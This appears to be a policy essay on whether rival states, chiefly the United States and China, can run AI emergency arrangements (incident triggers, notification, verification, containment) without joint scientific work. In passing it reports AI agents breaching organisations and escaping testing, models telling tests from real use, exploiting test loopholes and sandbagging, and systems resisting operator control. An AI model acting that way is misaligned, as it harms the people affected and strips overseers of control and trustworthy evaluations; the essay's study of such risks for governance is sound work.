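# Can international AI emergency arrangements work without scientific cooperation between rival states?

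## What an AI emergency arrangement has to do

An AI emergency arrangement is a standing agreement between states, binding or not, on how they warn each other of a dangerous incident involving AI, check what happened and respond to it. In the kind of case it is meant for, a company in country A runs an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on computers without a person approving each step. One night the agent gets into the payment systems of several banks in country B, A's rival, and corrupts their records. By early morning B's security service has traced the traffic to a data centre in A. B's government has until the banks open to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and A's government may not yet know that anything has happened.

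Parts of this scenario have already happened. In July 2026, Hawkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* that an agent of the American developer OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models, and that OpenAI at first did not realise it. A few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, its competitor Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Both companies told the public, whereas in the bank case B would have to hear about the incident from a rival, if it heard at all.

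The traces on B's machines would fit several explanations. A's government may have ordered the attack. A criminal group may have rented servers in A and run a model that anyone can download; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) links such models to many cases of misuse. Or nobody may have intended the damage. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental incidents, such as several automated systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial ones, in which the AI system itself works against human control. He recommends automatic cut-offs for accidental incidents and a planned series of escalating measures for adversarial ones. B therefore needs to know more than whether the damage was an accident or an attack, because if the agent is resisting its own operators,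 A may promise in good faith to switch it off and be unable to.

### Three terms from AI

The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth is part of the difficulty, because the same model can write payroll software and look for security flaws in a bank's network.

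A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often something dangerous, such as breaking into a network unaided or helping a novice work towards a biological weapon. The International AI Safety Report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

Loss of control has no agreed definition. The most useful one for emergencies is an incident in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Gruetzemacher adopts a much stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that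 regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If an agent breaks into a bank against its developer's wishes and the developer shuts it down the next morning, the incident meets the lower threshold but not the stricter definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that existing work often does not explain what "control" is. Two governments that promise to report any loss of control may therefore have committed to reporting quite different incidents.

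### An arrangement, not a limit on development

An emergency arrangement does not restrict AI development, unlike a treaty that limits what anyone may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. In it, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and each gathers information to check that nobody is breaking the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a two-stage version in which restrictions apply from the start while the parties work out how much preparedness would justify relaxing them.

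A treaty that limits AI development constrains its parties every day, and a party that obeys it while the other cheats falls behind. An emergency arrangement demands little until something has gone wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both are strong objections to a limit on development but weaker ones to a promise to call each other in an emergency, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Even in an emergency arrangement, though, if B wants proof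 of what A's agent was doing, it may ask for the same access to A's systems that a treaty inspector would want.

### The tasks, in order

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments would do badly if they improvised these arrangements during an emergency. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance created in response to a crisis works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 also led to international safety norms, but they were not in place when it happened.

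States therefore first need to agree, before any emergency, on triggers, the conditions that oblige or entitle a state to send a warning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call only for an alert, and those that other countries can ignore. A few events, including a developer's loss of control over its model, go into the first category even before anyone has confirmed any harm. The bank case would qualify at once if A's company admitted that it had lost control of the agent. If the company denied it, the classification would depend on how severe the damage was, which B would know better than A.

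Next, the arrangement has to carry warnings between governments. A notification is a message from one government to another that an incident has happened or is likely, and an incident channel is the people, procedures and lines through which notifications pass. A government can pass on only what it knows, and in AI the company will usually know first, so domestic reporting rules limit how fast any international warning can be. California's law is among the stricter ones. It gives large developers 24 hours to report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), which is too long for a government that must decide before the banks open.

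B then has to verify what A has told it, which means checking that a report or promise is true by means A cannot easily fake. B can do some of this alone, using its own network logs to see what the agent did on B's machines. But those logs do not show who instructed the agent, or whether anyone did. The company in A holds that record, and A's government could withhold or doctor it. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves it outside his framework.

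In his account, a response has two parts. Containment stops the damage by cutting off what the system needs to run, such as computing power, network connections or electricity. Neutralisation removes the system for good. Without it, the trouble may start again once containment ends, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other machines. In the bank case, much of what B would want to switch off is in A's territory. Gruetzemacher argues that handling a system that has spread across borders requires either coordination or a violation of another country's sovereignty. If B cuts off A's data centre by force, it attacks A over what may have been an accident.

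The last task is to keep the exchange working between incidents, perhaps through years when nothing happens. This is partly a political problem, because a government can stop answering the phone to show displeasure, and it is most likely to do so in tense periods, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The arrangement also needs technical upkeep. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of American disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s that continued to shape official planning long after the threats had changed. A list of AI triggers would probably become outdated much faster.

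A failure early in this sequence carries through to the later tasks. Gomez and colleagues found something similar when they tried their scheme on ten documented incidents. They found that triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data that somebody holds, so if either the definitions or the data have gaps, some incidents set off no trigger.

### Five grades of scientific cooperation

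Scientific cooperation here means technical work that rival states do together or in deliberate parallel. Arguments about it tend to go wrong when one side means a shared glossary and the other means a shared laboratory. A five-grade scale, from no cooperation to joint research, distinguishes these levels.

The main distinction, between coordination and collaboration, comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines coordination as acknowledging shared views, or agreeing on common goals and then pursuing them independently and in parallel. Its example is a statement that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul, which declared a common intent on AI and set up no joint work. Collaboration is the joint pursuit of a shared goal, as when the American and British AI safety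 institutes ran a testing exercise together. The paper uses "cooperation" to cover both.

| Grade | What the rivals do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each works alone and keeps its results to itself | Secret tests of a state's own models |
| Reading each other's publications | Each studies what the other makes public, without asking | Published papers and safety reports |
| Parallel work with shared definitions (coordination) | They agree on terms and goals, then each works at home | A common definition of an "AI incident", which Bucknall and colleagues suggest |
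| Joint tests (collaboration) | They run a test together and see the same results | The Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on nuclear verification methods |
| Joint research (collaboration) | They produce new knowledge or technology together | The International Space Station, with American and Russian partners |

Moving from coordination to collaboration is a major step for rival states. Under coordination, each side keeps its models, machines and data at home. In a joint test, people from both sides work with the same system, and the visitors may learn more than their hosts intended.

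States do not have to move through the grades in order, and the grade depends on who is cooperating. American and Chinese academics already cooperate at the highest grade. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers from these two countries work together more than those from any other pair. They also note that China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated far less.

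Some efforts fall between these levels. The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for safety research and leaves each country or company to pursue them, which makes it coordination. Its contributors come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The International AI Safety Report is closer to organised reading, because an international team summarises published research for governments. The United States and China both took part in the 2024 interim edition. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers, though many of its writers work at American institutions.

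### Three answers

One view is that an emergency arrangement needs only a communication channel, and the American position on the new channel comes closest to this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. This view has a reasonable basis, since B's worst mistake in the first hours would be to take an accident for an attack and strike back. A quick call from A makes that less likely, takes little effort and gives away no secrets. The obvious difficulty is that a government that had ordered an attack would make the same call. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend back-channels modelled on the Cold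 War's "red phones", but they want expert networks and technical shutdown tools as well.

The second answer is therefore that warnings are useless without shared science. On this view, B can act on a message from A only if the two sides mean the same thing by its terms and B can test it in a way both trust. The closest thing to a manifesto for this view came from an unofficial dialogue between experts who do not speak for their governments. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces the recommendations that leading Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on in Venice. The scientists ask states for emergency preparedness agreements, with incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires". They also ask for further scientific consensus on red lines and for international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods. They treat this research as part of the preparation,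 though they do not say that a warning without all this is worthless. They want funds for safety and verification research to eventually reach a third of all spending on AI research and development.

The third answer is to rely on one's own detection and defence. A rival may lie about an incident or not know of it, so B should build what it needs to detect and survive one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national system that counts precursors to harm as incidents, as other security-critical sectors do. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud servers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers could stop it. In their pilot, which rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. A state missing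 one of those might get little use out of the rest, or out of a warning. Gruetzemacher adds the political argument that a country can start hardening its infrastructure now without anyone agreeing to slow AI down. International joint action still ranks near the top of the capabilities in the pilot, and Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential once an incident crosses borders.

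Each answer is strongest on a different part of the problem. People who trust a phone line are mostly thinking about the warning, people who want shared science about triggers and checking, and people who prefer self-reliance about detection and response. A single verdict on the whole arrangement would hide these differences, so each answer has to be tested on each task separately, by asking what a state can do alone and what fails without joint work.

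## Choosing which safety research rivals can share

Before two rivals can agree on triggers or open a channel, they have to decide which technical work they are willing to do together. In the bank case, B would be better placed if engineers from both countries had already agreed on what counts as an agent out of control and how a company could show what instructions its agent had received. But both governments have reasons to keep those engineers apart, because people who check a rival's AI systems learn something about how they work, and some safety improvements also make a model more useful.

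Bucknall and colleagues, whose distinction between coordination and collaboration underlies the five grades, tried to separate the research rivals can share from the research they should do on their own. They named four risks and judged how much each applies to four areas of safety research.

### What a state risks by sharing

The most general worry is that joint safety work advances AI everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models better at their tasks as well as better behaved. A government that shares such research can't keep the gains to itself. Bucknall and colleagues note that if the gains include dangerous abilities, that may be a reason not to do the research even alone.

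A state in the lead also has to ask whether its rival will gain more from a joint project than it does. Even if both leave with the same results, the state that was behind has caught up a little, and it may have learned from the knowledge and equipment the leader brought.

Some of the secrets at risk have little to do with AI. Suppose A and B wanted to estimate how much damage an AI agent could do to B's payment systems. A useful estimate would require B to tell A in detail how those systems work and where they are weak, and A is the country B most fears an attack from.

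A partner may also use the project to do harm, by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will run, or by using shared computers for something other than the agreed experiments. Governments and companies already act on this fear. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned the model internally. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

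### Why protocols and verification carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues rated every combination of research area and risk, using only the words "minimal" and "moderate" and a step between them.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
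| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company's rules for handling a dangerous model or a common definition of an AI incident. They rate best in every column because drafting one mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. Even a subject as sensitive as protecting model weights could have a common standard, just as countries have agreed on cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own secure implementations private.

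The weakness of protocols is that states and companies use standards bodies to favour themselves. World trade rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this gives Chinese actors a pretext to make foreign companies in China follow telecommunications standards that Chinese actors had largely pushed through. They consider such misuse the exception. Still, a government that drafts AI triggers with a rival should expect the rival to propose definitions that mostly cover incidents other than its own.

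Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming a claim adds little to what a rival can build, and the two sides can decide in advance which claims are open to checking. On the same principle, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

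Some risk remains. Inspectors in a data centre would see which chips it holds and how its owner guards them, and a partner could hide a flaw in a joint tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. They also expect each side to have more trust in tools it helped build. But their low rating applies to research on methods. Using a method on A's agent the morning after the attack means examining A's actual systems, which is a much larger request.

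Evaluations are riskier to share. To find out how much harm a model can do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, and the techniques they use also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. Tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, and a joint test may give the rival access to the model. Tests for false or biased statements avoid most of these problems.

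Shared infrastructure means computers and software that partners use jointly for safety research. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a system for harmful purposes, although a partner on the same cluster might notice. Software for running tests is much less risky. The British and Singaporean institutes each published a testing platform, and an international group of institutes used both in a pilot exercise.

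These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and most of the differences between them are a single step. Bucknall and colleagues warn against concluding that rivals should avoid evaluations and infrastructure. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which convenes unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at one of those talks singled out verification as a subject for joint research. Someone more suspicious of such work might have rated verification hardware worse, since developing it can require deep knowledge of each side's chips.

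### The benefits

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area. A government deciding what to share also has to weigh those benefits, which may be largest where the risks are largest. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a Brookings Institution event in October 2026 that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits on either side. His examples were evaluating loss-of-control risks, testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and building sandboxes (closed test environments) that reliably contain a model.

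Most of that is evaluation work, which the table marks as riskier than protocols. It is also directly relevant to the kind of accident that emergency arrangements are meant to handle. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face reportedly escaped during testing, so a better sandbox might have prevented the incident.

In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Yaqi Li's prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, similarly urges Washington to treat unofficial research exchanges as intelligence rather than as a concession. This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it is a poor basis for cooperation, because Beijing would be afraid to expose the vulnerabilities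 that American officials hope to learn about.

An arrangement needs to offer something both governments see as a gain. Xiao points to a lower risk that either government retaliates for an accident. Research that helps them tell accidents from attacks is useful to both, even if one has better models.

The sceptics and Bucknall and colleagues disagree less than one might expect about where to begin. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings event that arms control does not suit AI at this stage, partly because the data needed to negotiate it do not exist. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic, which is roughly what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including incidents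 already in the public record.

Protocols are the obvious place to start for an emergency arrangement, because sharing them reveals few secrets and a warning is hard to interpret without them. Verification research is nearly as valuable, as long as both sides understand that agreeing on a method doesn't give either permission to use it. Joint evaluation is a harder decision, and probably makes sense first for problems such as sandbox design, where neither side has to show the other its models' most dangerous capabilities.

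### Sharing by one side alone

A state can also share safety technology without a joint project. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries recognised that they would benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

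The Americans could share lock technology without trusting the Soviet Union. A Soviet weapon that went off without orders would have endangered them too, so they gained from better Soviet locks even if Moscow offered nothing in return. This kind of sharing does not fit properly on the five-grade scale, because it goes further than letting a rival read one's publications but requires no agreed goals.

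As an AI counterpart, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. A country that had one might well want its rival to use it. But explaining the technique could reveal a good deal about the model, because an AI safeguard may depend on how the developer trained it. A lock is a separate part, so an engineer can describe it without describing the warhead.

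Ordinary publication can have a similar effect without any government deciding to share. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped defenders contain the OpenAI agent at Hugging Face. Safety rules also spread this way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers pledged to write frameworks stating the level of risk at which they would act. Only one Chinese company signed at the time. Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) how a Chinese industry alliance then produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They think ideas that each country adopts for its own reasons may last longer than rigid international frameworks.

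One-sided sharing can make an accident less likely, but it helps little once one has happened. Washington could not tell from what it had shared whether the Soviet Union had fitted the locks. In the bank case, even if B had published an excellent method for containing agents, it would not know whether A's company had used it.

### What Americans and Chinese publish together

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses data from Georgetown University. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* gives 12,200 joint papers for 2024 alone, double the number in 2015. The two sources must count differently, since ten years at even the 2015 rate would produce about 61,000 papers. According to Ellis's *New report shows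 China dominates in AI research* (2025), China is the strongest research partner of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

AI research collaboration between the United States and China has cooled, though less than the politics might suggest. Tech Monitor, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers fell in 2021 for the first time since at least 2010. It gave the probable cause as the China Initiative, an American programme against research espionage that the government ended in 2022. Yicai Global dates the cooling from 2020, though the 2024 total was still twice that of 2015. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation".

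All these figures cover AI as a whole. For safety, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 related articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 30% of those articles (13,500) had American authors and 12% (5,400) had Chinese authors, but the report doesn't give the number with both. The estimate also omits work published only in Chinese and uses a very broad definition of safety.

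Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the Americans' largest partner in AI safety since 2017, using data from the same observatory but leaving out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete. But more recently, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 joint papers on AI bias between the United States and the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and only 13 with China. American researchers had contributed to 389 papers in the sample, so about 3% of those had a Chinese partner. Bias is a narrow subject and these numbers are too small to overturn the broader finding, but they suggest that China's lead as a partner depends on which papers one counts as safety research.

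For an emergency arrangement, the contacts that scientists in rival states make by writing papers together probably matter more than how many papers they write. A joint paper contains only what both authors are free to publish, but a scientist who has worked with a colleague in the other country knows whom to ask and how far to trust the answer.

### Legal and institutional barriers

The United States openly uses export controls on semiconductors to preserve its lead in AI by keeping the most advanced chips from China. Related rules may require academics to check a research partner against sanctions lists, look for military links, and consult the Commerce Control List of export-controlled items, such as encryption software. Companies that invest across borders face separate screening.

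Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these tools are tailored to the particular technology. The rules are based on who the partner is and the general subject of the work. A project to define "AI incident" may therefore face some of the same obstacles as a project to test models for cyberattack skills, although the risks are quite different.

The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main AI research centres, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Singer and colleagues expected this to hamper contact with the Chinese bodies that work on AI safety, and in June 2025 they also pointed to proposed US legislation that would restrict joint AI research with China. Singapore, which is under no such constraint, has worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

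Researchers also hold back for fear of repercussions. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and that experts need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel harder or cause political trouble for their institutions. She recommends virtual platforms or meetings in third countries. Xiao works at a Chinese university centre that organises such exchanges, so she has a stake in promoting them, but the fall in joint papers after 2020 fits her account.

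Official bodies cannot easily overcome these barriers. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, and in 2024 these institutes formed an international network. The British institute, UK AISI (2026), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so Chinese specialists are absent from the main forum where government institutes compare testing methods.

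The network has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, released after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The American member had already changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, the center promised to use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". A forum with that purpose looks unlikely to invite China, though it still could one day.

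China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese universities, research centres and think tanks launched in Paris in February 2025. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association's website describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

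CnAISDA began much smaller than the British institute, which had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of £50 million a year. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models, although several of its members did. Its relationship to the Chinese government was unclear. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* called it a loose network without a secretariat.

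The same commentator later predicted, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that a new Chinese-led world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China has since launched that organisation in Shanghai, but CnAISDA was still active in July 2026. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) describes a workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including members of US and British conference delegations.

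CnAISDA could therefore be a useful host for work on shared protocols. It would be much less useful in an emergency. An American official who called it on the night of the bank attack would reach well-connected scholars, but nothing in its known structure lets them order a Chinese company to open its records or stop an agent.

### Scientific reports and unofficial dialogues

Scientists have built substitutes for the missing official cooperation. The largest is the International AI Safety Report 2026 by Bengio and colleagues, which has over 100 expert authors according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the previous edition. The 2026 report counts as organised reading on the five-grade scale. It appeared in early February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who read it that July could have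 learned what researchers knew about AI agents in general, but nothing about the agent involved in the attack. The report reviews published research, so it cannot draw on company logs or secret intelligence.

The Singapore Consensus goes a step further by coordinating research priorities. China Focus reports that the first version, which followed a conference in Singapore in April 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. Its priorities could direct money towards better verification or containment years before an emergency, but they could not help anyone identify an agent during one.

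A United Nations scientific panel would bring in more countries. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended an independent panel to survey AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year. The General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create one, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity. It gets the same grade as the report by Bengio and colleagues. A yearly survey might help governments notice when their list of triggers is outdated, but it would be too slow to help during an incident, which can be over in hours. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that political pressure may distort such scientific assessments.

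The unofficial dialogues are smaller and more candid. The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. When Li's essay was written, they had met five times, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. This is coordination, because the participants agreed on common limits and left others to build the tests for detecting breaches.

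Some of these scientists advise their governments, and in a crisis a call between two of them might clear up a technical misunderstanding. But they could speak only about what they knew, and neither could commit a government. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments hold the power to act in an emergency. She wants more systematic links between experts and policymakers, and suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

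The longest-running dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, began in October 2019. Private foundations fund it, so it does not depend on either government's budget. Li counts twelve rounds involving nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president.

Its main product is a glossary that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The experts compiled it jointly, but it offers governments coordination at most, since each can look up the other's definitions and keep using its own terms. Li found no mechanism that feeds the definitions into the work of the American standards agency. An official in Washington drafting an alert to Beijing could therefore use a term such as "loss of control"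 in a sense the glossary does not contain.

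## Agreeing what counts as an emergency

Even with a good shared glossary, an official in Washington would need an agreed trigger to know whether an incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. The trigger could be harm that has already happened, a dangerous ability that testers have measured in a model, or someone's judgement that serious harm is likely.

### Harm, capability or judgement

Harm is the easiest criterion to apply. In the bank case, the two governments might have agreed that A must report any AI incident that costs B more than a fixed sum. B can count its own losses without anyone inspecting a model. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds of this kind in California's law on frontier AI, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of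 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The drawback is delay, because under the same law the theft of a model's weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only once somebody has died or been injured. The developer may notice the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the model.

A capability trigger can work before anything has gone wrong. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for Chinese developers that sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on further development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining harmful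 biological agents, and the framework lists benchmark tests for it. The European Union's Seveso III directive on industrial accidents similarly bases a site's duties on how much of a dangerous substance it holds.

But a benchmark score is a much less reliable measure than a tonne of chlorine, which is the same in any country. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion published by the OECD, warns against relying on the analogy with nuclear power and aviation, where thresholds are precise and probabilistic. Researchers have also documented "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Rival states would probably also be reluctant to share what they find, because if one state warns another that its new model can break into bank networks unaided, it also reveals that it has a weapon.

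Judgement covers events that the other two miss. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have each developer write a "national security case" for a frontier system before deploying it. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. If A's company had claimed that its agent could not get out of its test environment, the company would have to report an escape even if the agent then did nothing.

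The developer usually judges how serious an event is, but it has a commercial reason to call the event minor. Even an honest developer can set the wrong threshold. Gomez and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI closed an account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the activity fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

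Penalties make judgement even less reliable. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and found that few reporting systems both learn from incidents and hold people responsible for them, because fear of a fine discourages reports. Civil aviation deals with this by keeping accident investigation separate from blame. Reporting to a rival government is riskier than reporting to a regulator, because the rival might respond to a candid report with sanctions. Rivals that use a trigger that depends on judgement therefore need a rule that giving a warning is not an admission of fault, like the EU's rule for companies that report AI incidents.

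### Eight questions about one incident

Gomez and colleagues' scheme sorts incidents into escalation, alert and no action, and uses all three kinds of trigger to some extent. An official works through eight criteria in order and stops at the first one that determines the category.

| Criterion | What follows from a yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Go on; a confident no ends the process |
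| 2. Is the system in scope? | Go on |
| 3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have weights of a dangerous model leaked, or has a developer lost control? | Escalate at once |
| 4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern? | Add up the harm from the related incidents |
| 5. Has harm in any recognised category reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Has harm crossed borders, or does stopping its spread need action abroad? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
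| 7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate |
| 8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert |

Gomez and colleagues borrowed from disaster relief, public health, cybersecurity, financial regulation, nuclear safety, aviation and heavy industry. The immediate triggers in the third criterion resemble a list of diseases that countries must always report. The fourth follows an EU rule that requires financial firms to treat small computer failures with the same root cause as a single major incident if, within six months, they together amount to one.

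For AI, the paper suggests shorter windows of about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a shared pattern of use, and 90 days for the same behaviour appearing in different models. A developer can spot the first kind alone. Spotting the other two takes a central body that receives reports from many developers, and no such body covers both the United States and China.

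The fifth criterion takes its scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. On that scale, Level 4 is "severe" and Level 5 is "catastrophic". Gomez and colleagues keep such thresholds separate from the criteria, so two governments could agree on the criteria but still disagree about the thresholds.

To measure permanent harm, they define D as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1. An official estimates D separately for four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring data and models, and restoring the wider society. If B could recover 95% of its corrupted bank records, D for the data would be 0.05. If the developer can never regain control, D is 1 at that stage and every later one. Since nobody knows D in the first hours, the official uses the worst value that fits the first reports and revises it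 later. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that if the official decides early that an incident is minor, some responses may no longer be possible when better information arrives.

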